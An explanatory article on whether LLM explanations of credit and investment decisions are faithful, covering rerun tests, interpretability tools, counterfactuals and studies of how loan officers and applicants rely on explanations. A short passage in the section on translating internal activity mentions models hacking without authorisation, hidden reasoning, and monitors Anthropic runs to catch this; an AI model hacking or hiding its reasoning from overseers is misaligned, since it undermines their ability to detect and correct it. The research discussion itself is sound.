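Some explanations are inaccurate or don't make sense, whether or not they reflect what caused the decision. Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, checked for both problems. The researchers, from American Express, gave three very small models (two to four billion weights) a German credit dataset published in 1994. They first removed outdated details, such as sums in Deutsche Marks, and simplified the remaining numbers.

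The researchers then annotated each model's explanations for 100 borrowers, half from each class. Between 16% and 32% of the explanations contained a factual error, depending on the model and the class of borrower. Between 52% and 82% contradicted themselves, for instance by presenting a weakness as a reason for a favourable rating. The paper calls this self-contradiction a problem of "causality", but it concerns the logic of the text, not what caused the rating. An explanation could pass both checks and still misrepresent how the model reached its rating.

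The accuracy figures raise a more basic doubt. On data with equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, two of the three models were right 51% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines precision (the share of positive ratings that are correct) with recall (the share of positive cases found). A model that rated every borrower positive would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

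So these two models seem to have given nearly every borrower the same rating. If so, an individual borrower's details can hardly have affected the result, whatever details appeared in the explanation. Llama 3.2 3B was more accurate, at 68%.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that errors in an explanation are statistically related to errors in the rating, so a lender might treat an error in the explanation as a warning that the rating is wrong. Their statistics don't support this conclusion, though it is plausible. They ran a chi-squared test on each group of 50 borrowers. With 50 cases and two yes-or-no properties, a test of whether the properties are related can't produce a value above 50, but eight of their 12 values are higher, up to 96.24. The values fit a different test, of whether the four combinations (right or wrong rating, with or without an error in the explanation) are equally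 common. That test can give a significant result just because errors in explanations are fairly rare.

### Changing the reason and rerunning the model

A better test is the kind of rerun that exposed the applicant's short credit history, with many runs of each version. If an LLM gives her debt payments as the reason for refusing her, the results might look like this:

| Change to the application | Refusals if the stated reason is true | Refusals if it is false |
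|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Debt payments cut to 25% of income | 30% | 90% |
| Credit history extended to ten years | 90% | 30% |

The tester should also change features together, because a model that refuses anyone with heavy debts or two late payments would still refuse an applicant with both if only one were corrected.

Neither of AlMarri's studies included this test, and neither Geng and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues ran it. AlMarri's SHAP calculations involve the right kind of rerun, but the researchers compared the results with a model's general statements about a feature, not with its stated reasons for a particular decision. Geng and colleagues propose a related future experiment in which they would give an LLM a shuffled ranking and see whether it follows the ranking or its prior assumptions about credit.

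The closest experiment so far, in Liu and Liu's *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), concerns investment advice. Liu and Liu wrote a specific risk disclosure, such as a large settlement payment, for each of 12 American companies and placed it in the company's filing. They asked a model for an investment judgment, then replaced the disclosure with neutral text of the same length and asked again. The difference between the two judgments shows how much the disclosure mattered. They repeated this while padding the filing with unrelated text, from 2,000 tokens up to 128,000.

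In the shortest version, the disclosure raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became indistinguishable from that of swapping one neutral passage for another. Yet when asked directly about the disclosure, the model still found the facts for all 12 companies at 128,000 tokens. In 20 complete annual reports with real disclosures, removing the passage made essentially no difference to the judgment, although the model could retrieve it in all 20 cases.

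The effect persisted at greater lengths in more capable models. The largest model with downloadable weights still showed an effect of 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. In a stronger commercial model, the effect fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from noise. Extended reasoning before the answer did not restore the effect in the main model, but a short structured restatement of the key facts just before the question raised it to 8.5 points. That is more than twice the effect in the short filing, so a bank using this fix should check that the model doesn't give the restated facts too much weight.

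Liu and Liu didn't collect the models' stated reasons, so their experiment can't show how often a model cites a disclosure that it ignored. It does show that this could happen. For example, a credit memo could quote a late payment from page 90 of the applicant's file, link to the right line and list it among the reasons, even though the model would have made the same recommendation without that page.

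### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can also bypass the stated reasons and examine the numbers a model computes while it works. This requires downloadable weights or the provider's help. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers for, and a single number may respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the numbers at one point in the model as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Ideally, each remaining entry stands for one concept. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give the standard form:

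h = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x′ = W₂h

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

Here x is the model's original list of numbers, h is the longer list, and x′ is an approximation of x rebuilt from h. W₁, W₂ and b are learned in training, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training aims to minimise the loss, which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty of α times the total size of the entries in h. With α = 0.1, a list whose entries total 4 and leave an error of 0.5 has a loss of 0.9. A list that totals 9 and leaves an error of 0.2 has a loss of 1.1, so training favours the simpler list. Another AI model then reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and suggests a label, such as "references to London".

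Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, applied such methods to GPT-2 and Gemma models in experiments on credit risk, trading, sentiment and bias. They believed theirs was the first application in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services* (2024) had covered the subject a year earlier. Both papers present these methods as a way to make the use of LLMs in finance safer or more accountable, but the work so far has used small models.

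*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 9B. The numbers they rebuild go back into the model, which continues from there, so a bank could run an internal version of the better test. It could turn down an entry labelled "late payments" and see whether a refusal becomes less likely. If it only observed that the entry was active, it would know that the model had registered the late payments, but not whether they affected the decision.

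Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) selects the concepts that best predict whether earnings will surprise the market. *Sparse Reasoning Chains* comes closer to replacing a model's stated reasons. It extracts the concepts active inside a model as it assesses a company's risk, then has an LLM turn them into a readable account with evidence from the call. The paper reports that these accounts are more faithful than the model's own explanations and more coherent than a list of concepts.

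The approach is promising, but it adds two possible sources of error. The label on a concept may be wrong, and the LLM that writes the account may add a plausible link between concepts that the first model never made. Geng's copying experiment suggests that LLMs can preserve a list when told to do nothing else, but turning a list into a story gives them much more freedom.

### Translating internal activity into text

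A newer method works without the list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model at Anthropic. One copy describes a set of internal numbers in words, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about the originals.

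The descriptions can reveal things the model has inferred about a user but not mentioned, such as gender or occupation. A bank could use them to check whether a lending model had inferred an applicant's sex from her file, but it would still have to test whether the inference affected the decision. Liu and Liu looked inside a model and found that it still encoded the risk disclosure at the point where it had read it, even in filings so long that the disclosure no longer influenced the judgment.

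Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and a pair of models could in principle settle on wording that helps with the rebuilding but misleads a human reader. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main case studies with independent methods.

The best recent assessment of these tools is *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic's interpretability team published on December 3. The team reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use. But it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from its long-standing aim of explaining neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier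 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.).

Anthropic's reasons for the change also bear on stated reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The AISI measured the same trend in OpenAI's models. If this trend continues, these tools will matter more.

Anthropic uses its monitors to detect misbehaviour such as unauthorised hacking. A tool that does this well may be poor at ranking the three main reasons for refusing a loan, but nobody seems to have tested this. A bank that runs a model on its own machines could run the test, because Anthropic has published both its training code and finished translators for several popular open models. With a closed model, the provider would have to run the translator and share the results.

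## Can counterfactuals tell an applicant what would have changed the decision?

A bank can change the applicant's debt figure and rerun the model to find out whether lower debt would have won her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people these results as explanations. In their example, a lender tells a customer that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have offered him one if his income had been £45,000.

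"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" argued, before the GDPR took effect, that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation. It therefore proposed that firms voluntarily offer counterfactuals for both approvals and refusals, whether or not a person took part in the decision. The Court of Justice has since found such a right in the GDPR, and suggested that one way to satisfy it is to tell people how a change in their data would have changed the result.

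### The nearest application that passes

Almost anyone would get the loan with no debts, a spotless record and thirty years of credit history, but telling the applicant so explains little about her own refusal. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that produces a different result:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's output for that copy, and y′ is the target output. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the copy differs from the original. The weight λ sets how much the gap between f(x′) and y′ counts, and the search raises λ until that gap is small enough.

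The model gave the applicant a 0.80 probability of refusal. If the lender refuses at 0.50 or more, the target could be 0.49. Leaving her application unchanged misses the target by 0.31, at a distance of zero. Cutting her debt payments to 33% of income meets the target, at a distance of about 1.9. With λ = 10, the unchanged application has a loss of 10 × 0.31² = 0.96, which is less than 1.9, so the search would leave it unchanged. With λ = 100, its loss is 9.6, so the search would choose the lower debt payments.

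The distance needs some care, because percentage points, missed payments and years have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The sum runs over all features k. A change therefore counts as small if applicants commonly differ by that much. With invented MADs of 7 percentage points for debt payments, 1 for late payments and 3 years for credit history, the applicant's options look like this:

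| Change | Probability of refusal | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Refused | 0 |
| Debt payments from 46% to 25% of income | 0.40 | Approved | 3.0 |
| Debt payments from 46% to 33% of income | 0.49 | Approved | 1.9 |
| Late payments from 2 to 0 | 0.45 | Approved | 2.0 |
| Credit history from 3 to 10 years | 0.70 | Refused | 2.3 |

(If more than half of a lender's applicants have no late payments, the MAD for late payments is zero and the formula divides by zero. The lender would then have to choose another scale.)

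Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which keeps the explanation short. Wachter and colleagues compared this measure with others on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With plain squared distances, the search proposed impossible values, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the MAD version, the search changed only the exam score and, for the Black students in the examples, their race.

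Those counterfactuals showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But the same network's counterfactuals for the white students never changed race. So a counterfactual that leaves an applicant's race or postcode unchanged doesn't show that the lender ignored it. Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistics for detecting bias.

### Explanation and recourse

The applicant would have got the loan if her debt payments had been lower, or if she had made no late payments. Both explanations are true, but only the first gives her recourse, meaning a change she can make. She can't undo her two late payments, although they will drop out of the one-year record if she waits.

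Even a target of "33% of income" doesn't tell the applicant which change to make. Her income is $3,000 a month and her debt payments are $1,380. She could reach the target by cutting her payments by $390, or by keeping them and raising her income to about $4,180. A counterfactual stated as a ratio covers both options, although they require very different things of her.

The late payments are still worth reporting. If the bank recorded an on-time payment as late, the applicant can use the second explanation to see which line of her file to check. Without it, she might have to check everything the lender holds on her.

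Her short credit history appears in neither explanation, because ten years of history wouldn't have changed the decision by itself. Her short history did contribute to the decision, with a Shapley value of 0.067. Counterfactuals for single features can leave out a factor that counted against the applicant if changing that factor alone wouldn't have changed the decision.

Reporting only the nearest counterfactual would be a poor rule, because the answer the applicant receives would depend on how finely the lender searched. If the lender tests only the reference applicant's values, clearing the late payments (a distance of 2.0) is nearer than cutting the debt (3.0). If it also tests the values in between, cutting the debt to 33% (1.9) is nearest. Wachter and colleagues think several varied counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the closest one, and that the choice should take into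 account what the person can change. An American refusal letter would need to mention both debt and late payments anyway, since each could have decided the case.

### Searching a model that returns only text

Wachter and colleagues ran their search on small networks whose weights they had, so they could calculate which changes would move the output towards the target. A bank that rents an LLM doesn't have the model's weights, so it has to search by trial and error.

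When only one number varies, the quickest way to find the limit is to keep halving the gap between a value the model approves and one it refuses. The lender knows that the model approves the applicant at 25% and refuses her at 46%. It tries 35% (refused), 30% (approved), 32% (approved), 33% (approved) and 34% (refused). These five queries place the limit between 33% and 34%.

The halving method works only if the model switches between approval and refusal once. An LLM might approve at 33%, refuse at 31% and approve again at 28%, and halving could miss this. A cautious lender would test all 20 whole percentages in between. It could also test every combination of 22 debt levels, three numbers of late payments and eight lengths of history, which takes 528 queries. Testing every combination is impractical with twenty features, but the lender could try changing each feature alone and then each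 of the 190 pairs.

The lender should then test the final answer again. In another experiment, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give women a diabetes risk score of 0.50, but the examples they printed scored 0.51. In the loan example, a score of 0.51 would still mean a refusal.

The nearest counterfactual also lies where a model is least consistent. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reworded a question about people's incomes in 50 ways. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the point where its answer changed. If 33% falls in a band like that, the applicant could reach it and still be refused. The lender could tell her 30% instead, which is harder for her to reach but safer advice.

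### What counts as a valid edit

When a prompt lists one fact per line, the lender only has to replace a number. In real files, the same fact appears in several places. If the lender changes 46% to 33% but leaves in a letter in which the applicant describes her repayments as crushing, the file becomes inconsistent. The lender should change one fact everywhere it appears and keep the rest, so that the edited file describes a person who could exist.

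Karvonen and colleagues had to set similar rules for the automated prompt edits they used to explain odd behaviour in LLMs. They left out edits that changed several things at once, because nobody could tell which change had made the difference. They also left out cases in which trivial rewording shifted the output for no apparent reason. They counted an edit as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points.

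Edits to ordinary prose are harder to get right. Dobiczek's 2024 master's thesis, *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, compared three programs that rewrite sentences to change how a language model classifies them. The model classified sentences from the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee as dovish (leaning towards lower rates), hawkish (towards higher rates) or neutral.

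Three programs edited a dovish sentence about how market-based measures of inflation compensation had remained low. Polyjuice changed "low" to "high", which is a sensible edit. RELITC, which replaces the words that mattered most to the model, produced the meaningless phrase "inflation unemployment". PPLM, which keeps the start of a sentence and writes a new ending, added a clause about consumer prices. Polyjuice did much worse on another example, turning a sentence about long-term unemployment into one about how many members an unnamed group had in each of three years.

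Dobiczek asked native English speakers to grade 300 of these edited sentences for fluency, and asked central bank employees whether the edits were realistic for their field. Both groups preferred methods that made minimal changes. The bank employees' comments suggested that misusing a specialist term can make a sentence less believable than using none. Most of the automatic measures for scoring such edits didn't track the human ratings, but the size of the edit was strongly related to fluency. A lender that generates edits to loan files would therefore do well to have a loan officer read a sample of them.

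### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A loan officer could skip the search and ask the LLM what would have changed its answer. The reply is a prediction about how the model would behave, and it may be wrong. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested such predictions by having a model answer a question, rewrite the question so that its answer would change to a given alternative, and then answer the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The rewrite counted as valid if the model gave the alternative answer.

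They tested seven models on six kinds of question, three of which resemble financial work. One covered decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Another asked whether someone described in census data earned more than $50,000, and a third whether a tweet about financial news was positive, negative or neutral for the market. In the table, edit size is the amount of text changed in valid rewrites, as a percentage of the longer version.

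| Model | Decisions: valid | Edit size | Income: valid | Edit size | Tweets: valid | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 61% | 6% | 69% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 30% | 67% | 9% | 88% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 32% | 68% | 32% | 82% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84% | 14% | 53% | 5% | 82% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 27% | 0% | None valid | 86% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 23% | 100% | 14% | 75% | 51% |
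| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84% | 30% | 34% | 12% | 77% | 35% |

Gemma 2 9B scored low because it rarely wrote a counterfactual at all for the decisions or the income questions. The other results are harder to dismiss. Five of the seven models changed at least 40% of the text in their valid tweets. An edit that large shows that the model can write a tweet with a different message, but it doesn't show which words determined the original answer.

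Checking a rewrite in a fresh conversation can greatly change whether it counts as valid. On the income questions, 53% of Mistral Small's rewrites were valid in a fresh conversation, but 99% were valid when the model could still see its first answer and the request for a rewrite. An officer who stays in the same chat and asks "So would you approve her now?" could therefore get a yes that the next real application won't get. The effect went the other way for Llama 3.3 70B on the decisions about people, where validity fell from 90% to 77% when the model could see the earlier exchange.

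Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked the models to identify the parts of the text behind their answer and change only those. This comes close to the test missing from the studies of credit explanations, which is to change the stated reason and rerun the model. On the decisions about people, validity fell for every model, to between 17% and 84%. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 90% to 47%. A rewrite might have failed because the model named the wrong reason, or because it named the right one and changed it too little, but the applicant couldn't rely on the result in either case.

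Mayne and colleagues compared the models' edits with the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer. They used simplified questions with two to four features, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. Each question had fewer than 2,000 combinations of feature values, so they could ask each model about every one and map exactly where its answers changed. The seven models included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

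When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models' answers were usually valid but proposed far larger changes than necessary. The answers from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but they overshot by 16% to 50% of the possible range, depending on the question. One question asked how a house would have to differ for its predicted price to exceed $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, o3 chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. The equivalent advice to an applicant would be to have no debts, no late payments and a very long credit history.

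When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income question, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and questions, the models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time. This failure is more dangerous for a borrower because, if an LLM tells her that 44% would have been enough, she might spend months getting there and then be refused again.

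Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes of the failures. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, and 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. In 30 chains of thought, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model were making the decision, which is a better clue to the cause. But telling it to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

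Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer. Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that human readers had marked as important. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with general ability, but their task was harder. A model can correctly predict that replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" will change its verdict on a film review without being able to state whether its own limit for debt is 33% or 38%.

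Kalyvas and colleagues found the same problem with asking for reasons first. The edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked, but they were less faithful because fewer of them changed the answer. None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026, so today's best models could be considerably more accurate, but a lender can use a few queries to check any counterfactual a model writes.

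Reading the model's internals doesn't yet replace those queries. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change that model's behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a tool that answers questions about a model's internal numbers did not improve its performance. The same was true for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually described both the subject of the edit and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

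### Will the advice hold up?

Even if the lender has tested its counterfactual properly, an applicant who tries to cut her debt payments to 33% of income may be unable to change that figure without changing others. If she combines her debts into one new loan and closes her oldest account, her credit history might shrink from three years to one, and the lender never tested 33% with a one-year history. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent. They reply that a lender can change several features together to describe a more realistic future. But the lender would then have to guess how she will reduce her debts. The objection doesn't apply if she only wants to correct a mistake, because replacing a wrong debt figure with the right one leaves the rest of her file unchanged.

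She could also improve the figure without becoming any more likely to repay. Spreading her existing loans over more years would lower her monthly payments, but she would still owe just as much. A counterfactual describes what would change the decision, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the belief behind a decision need not match reality. Someone may trust a person because she is a Capricorn, and it would then be true that they would not have trusted her if she had a different star sign.

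LLMs add a stranger version of this problem, because wording alone can change their output. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. If a lender finds that a loan decision depends on a phrase like that, it should fix the defect rather than advise applicants to change their wording. For ordinary features, it can check its records for whether borrowers who made the same change repaid more often.

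Having many true answers creates a different risk, because a lender can pick the one that suits it. It could tell the applicant only about her late payments, and she might never learn that paying off $390 a month of debt would have been enough. Offering several counterfactuals reduces this risk, but Wachter and colleagues left open how many are sufficient and how to measure distance in each field. The lender could set a rule before it sees any case, such as reporting the smallest sufficient change for every feature that can reverse the decision alone, and using pairs of features only if no single feature can. For this applicant, the rule produces two sentences, one about debt and one about late payments.

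The most serious objection is that the lender may change its model or its standards before she returns. Suppose she gets her debt payments down to 25%, which gives her a refusal probability of 0.40. In the meantime the lender has started refusing at 0.40 instead of 0.50, so it turns her down again. The original explanation was true, because payments of 25% would have got her the loan when she first applied, but she took it as a promise about later applications.

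Wachter and colleagues suggest two ways to turn a counterfactual into a promise. The lender could keep using the same version of the model for the applicant's next application, or it could agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated condition within a certain period. A bank that rents its LLM may be unable to keep the same version, because the supplier can retire it. The contract works with any model, but the lender carries the risk that she loses her job or that lending conditions worsen. It would probably want to limit the offer to a few months and require that nothing else in her file has worsened. A lender unwilling to promise anything should at least write "would have approved" and add that its criteria may change. It should also calculate the counterfactual on the day of the decision, while the model that made it is still available.

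Lenders also worry that applicants will game the system, a risk Dehghanighobadi and colleagues mention too. Wachter and colleagues answer that counterfactuals reveal much less than the full workings of a model, provided the firm limits how many it gives out. The risk also depends on the feature. If the applicant really pays off part of her debt, the lender has got what it wanted and can confirm the new figure from her loan statements. A free-text box about the purpose of the loan is easier to exploit, because she can write whatever scores well and nobody can check it. The case for withholding counterfactuals is clearest in fraud detection, where telling a thief which smaller payment would have gone through would help with the next attempt.

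## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A true explanation doesn't guarantee that a loan officer will reject bad advice or that an applicant will notice a mistake in her file. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance). Overall accuracy can hide the difference between these errors, because an explanation that makes people agree with everything will look helpful whenever the model is usually right.

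### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people predict apartment prices with a model's help, and found that showing them more information could make the model's mistakes harder to notice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't improve the results further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed the people it advised, so people would have done better just by agreeing with it more often.

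Explanations written by LLMs have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an LLM's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included a written explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the LLM.

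| Included with the answer | Agreement when the LLM was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with bare answers was higher when they were wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations alone increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.

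The best choice depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, people who saw only sources answered 52.6% of questions correctly, against 51.5% for sources with an explanation. If the LLM had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the order would have reversed:

sources only = 0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8% = 69.2%

explanation and sources = 0.9 × 79.9% + 0.1 × 23.1% = 74.2%

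The explanation would then improve results on average but make people worse at catching the LLM's remaining errors. A bank that uses officers mainly to catch those errors might reasonably prefer to show them only the sources.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the LLM answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

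Written analysis doesn't always change what people do. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), it had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance when people predicted incomes or reoffending. But it may influence refusals more than approvals. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment where people evaluated ideas with an LLM's recommendations. Explanations made them especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, even when that advice was wrong. If loan officers react similarly, the lender may never notice the mistakes, because it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

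### How often people open the sources

Most of Kim's participants (189 of 308) never opened a source in the four tasks that had them, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may come from more careful people choosing to click. Kim's sources were real and mostly accurate, so clicking would help less with the web reports that Onweller and colleagues tested, in which the cited pages often didn't support the claims.

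*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%, yet the students' satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5. People seem to check even less when nobody has asked them to judge accuracy. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), only 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary.

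None of these people were bank staff, who risk more by approving a memo with a wrong figure. But a bank can easily record how often its officers open the cited payslip, and it should do so before counting their checks as a safeguard.

### Tests on loans and fraud

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people with little lending experience each judged eight loan requests. The odds that people followed the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it displayed high confidence as when it displayed low confidence. Counterfactuals and lists of important features seemed to raise the odds of a correct decision by roughly 48% and 40%, respectively, but neither result met the study's threshold for statistical significance.

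Cau and Spano also conclude from follow-up tests that counterfactuals made people follow correct advice more often but could confuse them when the advice was correct. These findings are hard to reconcile, because people who follow correct advice decide correctly. The analyses may have used different comparison groups. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than lists of features.

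Professionals don't necessarily benefit more from explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe and colleagues, 2022) tested them on three fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions with each of three explanation tools, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and 500 under each of two conditions without explanations. The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, relative to what perfect decisions would have earned. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports that the explanations did not improve the analysts' performance, and looks for useful information in them that the analysts might have missed. Three analysts are too few to settle the matter, but their task was much closer to real work than a quiz about lungs and skin.

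A field experiment on loan applications had a better result. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) gave evaluators either limited or rich information about borrowers, and showed some of them the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu explains in an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that seeing the rationale didn't make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted, though disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

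The evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons appeared to contradict each other. Contradictions also helped Kim's participants. A lender that uses an LLM to turn a list of factors into smooth prose might therefore remove contradictions that its officers need to see.

Officers also need a reason to read the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of default. Participants were more likely to override profit-maximising advice if an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests participants preferred not to know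 about the discrimination.

Real loan officers may know things about a borrower that aren't in the file, such as how well she runs her business. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a small-business lender and found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more of this "soft" information. Participants in laboratory studies don't have it, so those studies may understate how well officers can spot bad advice about borrowers they have met. Laboratory results are probably a better guide to online consumer loans, where the officer sees only the file.

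Investors who get advice directly from an LLM have no professional to check it. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study, found that such investors don't necessarily recognise good advice and so may act on bad advice.

### Applicants who feel informed

The largest of these experiments tested whether ordinary people can spot a wrong credit decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, showed 8,860 British adults five invented applications. Participants imagined that they were the applicant and either accepted or challenged each decision, earning money for correct answers. Everyone saw the applicant's profile, with one of four explanations:

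- **Data:** all the data available to the algorithm, their sources and the averages for past applicants
- **Features:** only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction
- **Combined:** the features it considered, with their importance, direction, sources and averages
- **Combined with rule:** the same, plus the exact rule that decided the case

The table gives the share of correct judgements with the data explanation, and the change in percentage points with each of the others.

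| Decision | Data | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal due to wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal due to a single fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| *Confident they could challenge a wrong decision* | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

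People were good at spotting wrong data, in this case a debt collection account that the algorithm had counted but the applicant's profile showed she didn't have. They were much worse at spotting bad logic, such as ignoring an income of £280,000, and telling them more about the logic made them even worse at it. Belton and colleagues suggest that people shown a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense.

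The three explanations that lowered overall accuracy also made people more confident and improved some kinds of understanding. With the data explanation, 67% of people could identify the most important feature, and the share was 16 to 18 points higher with the others. So a lender that surveyed its customers, or even tested whether they knew the main reasons, could conclude that its letters worked well even though they had made customers less likely to challenge a bad decision.

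The experiment differs from real lending in ways that affect these numbers. Three of the four refusals were wrong, presumably a far higher share than at a real lender, and the researchers defined "wrong" using their own simplified predictions of missed payments. Participants could also compare the algorithm's data with a correct profile, whereas a real applicant may never see the lender's data.

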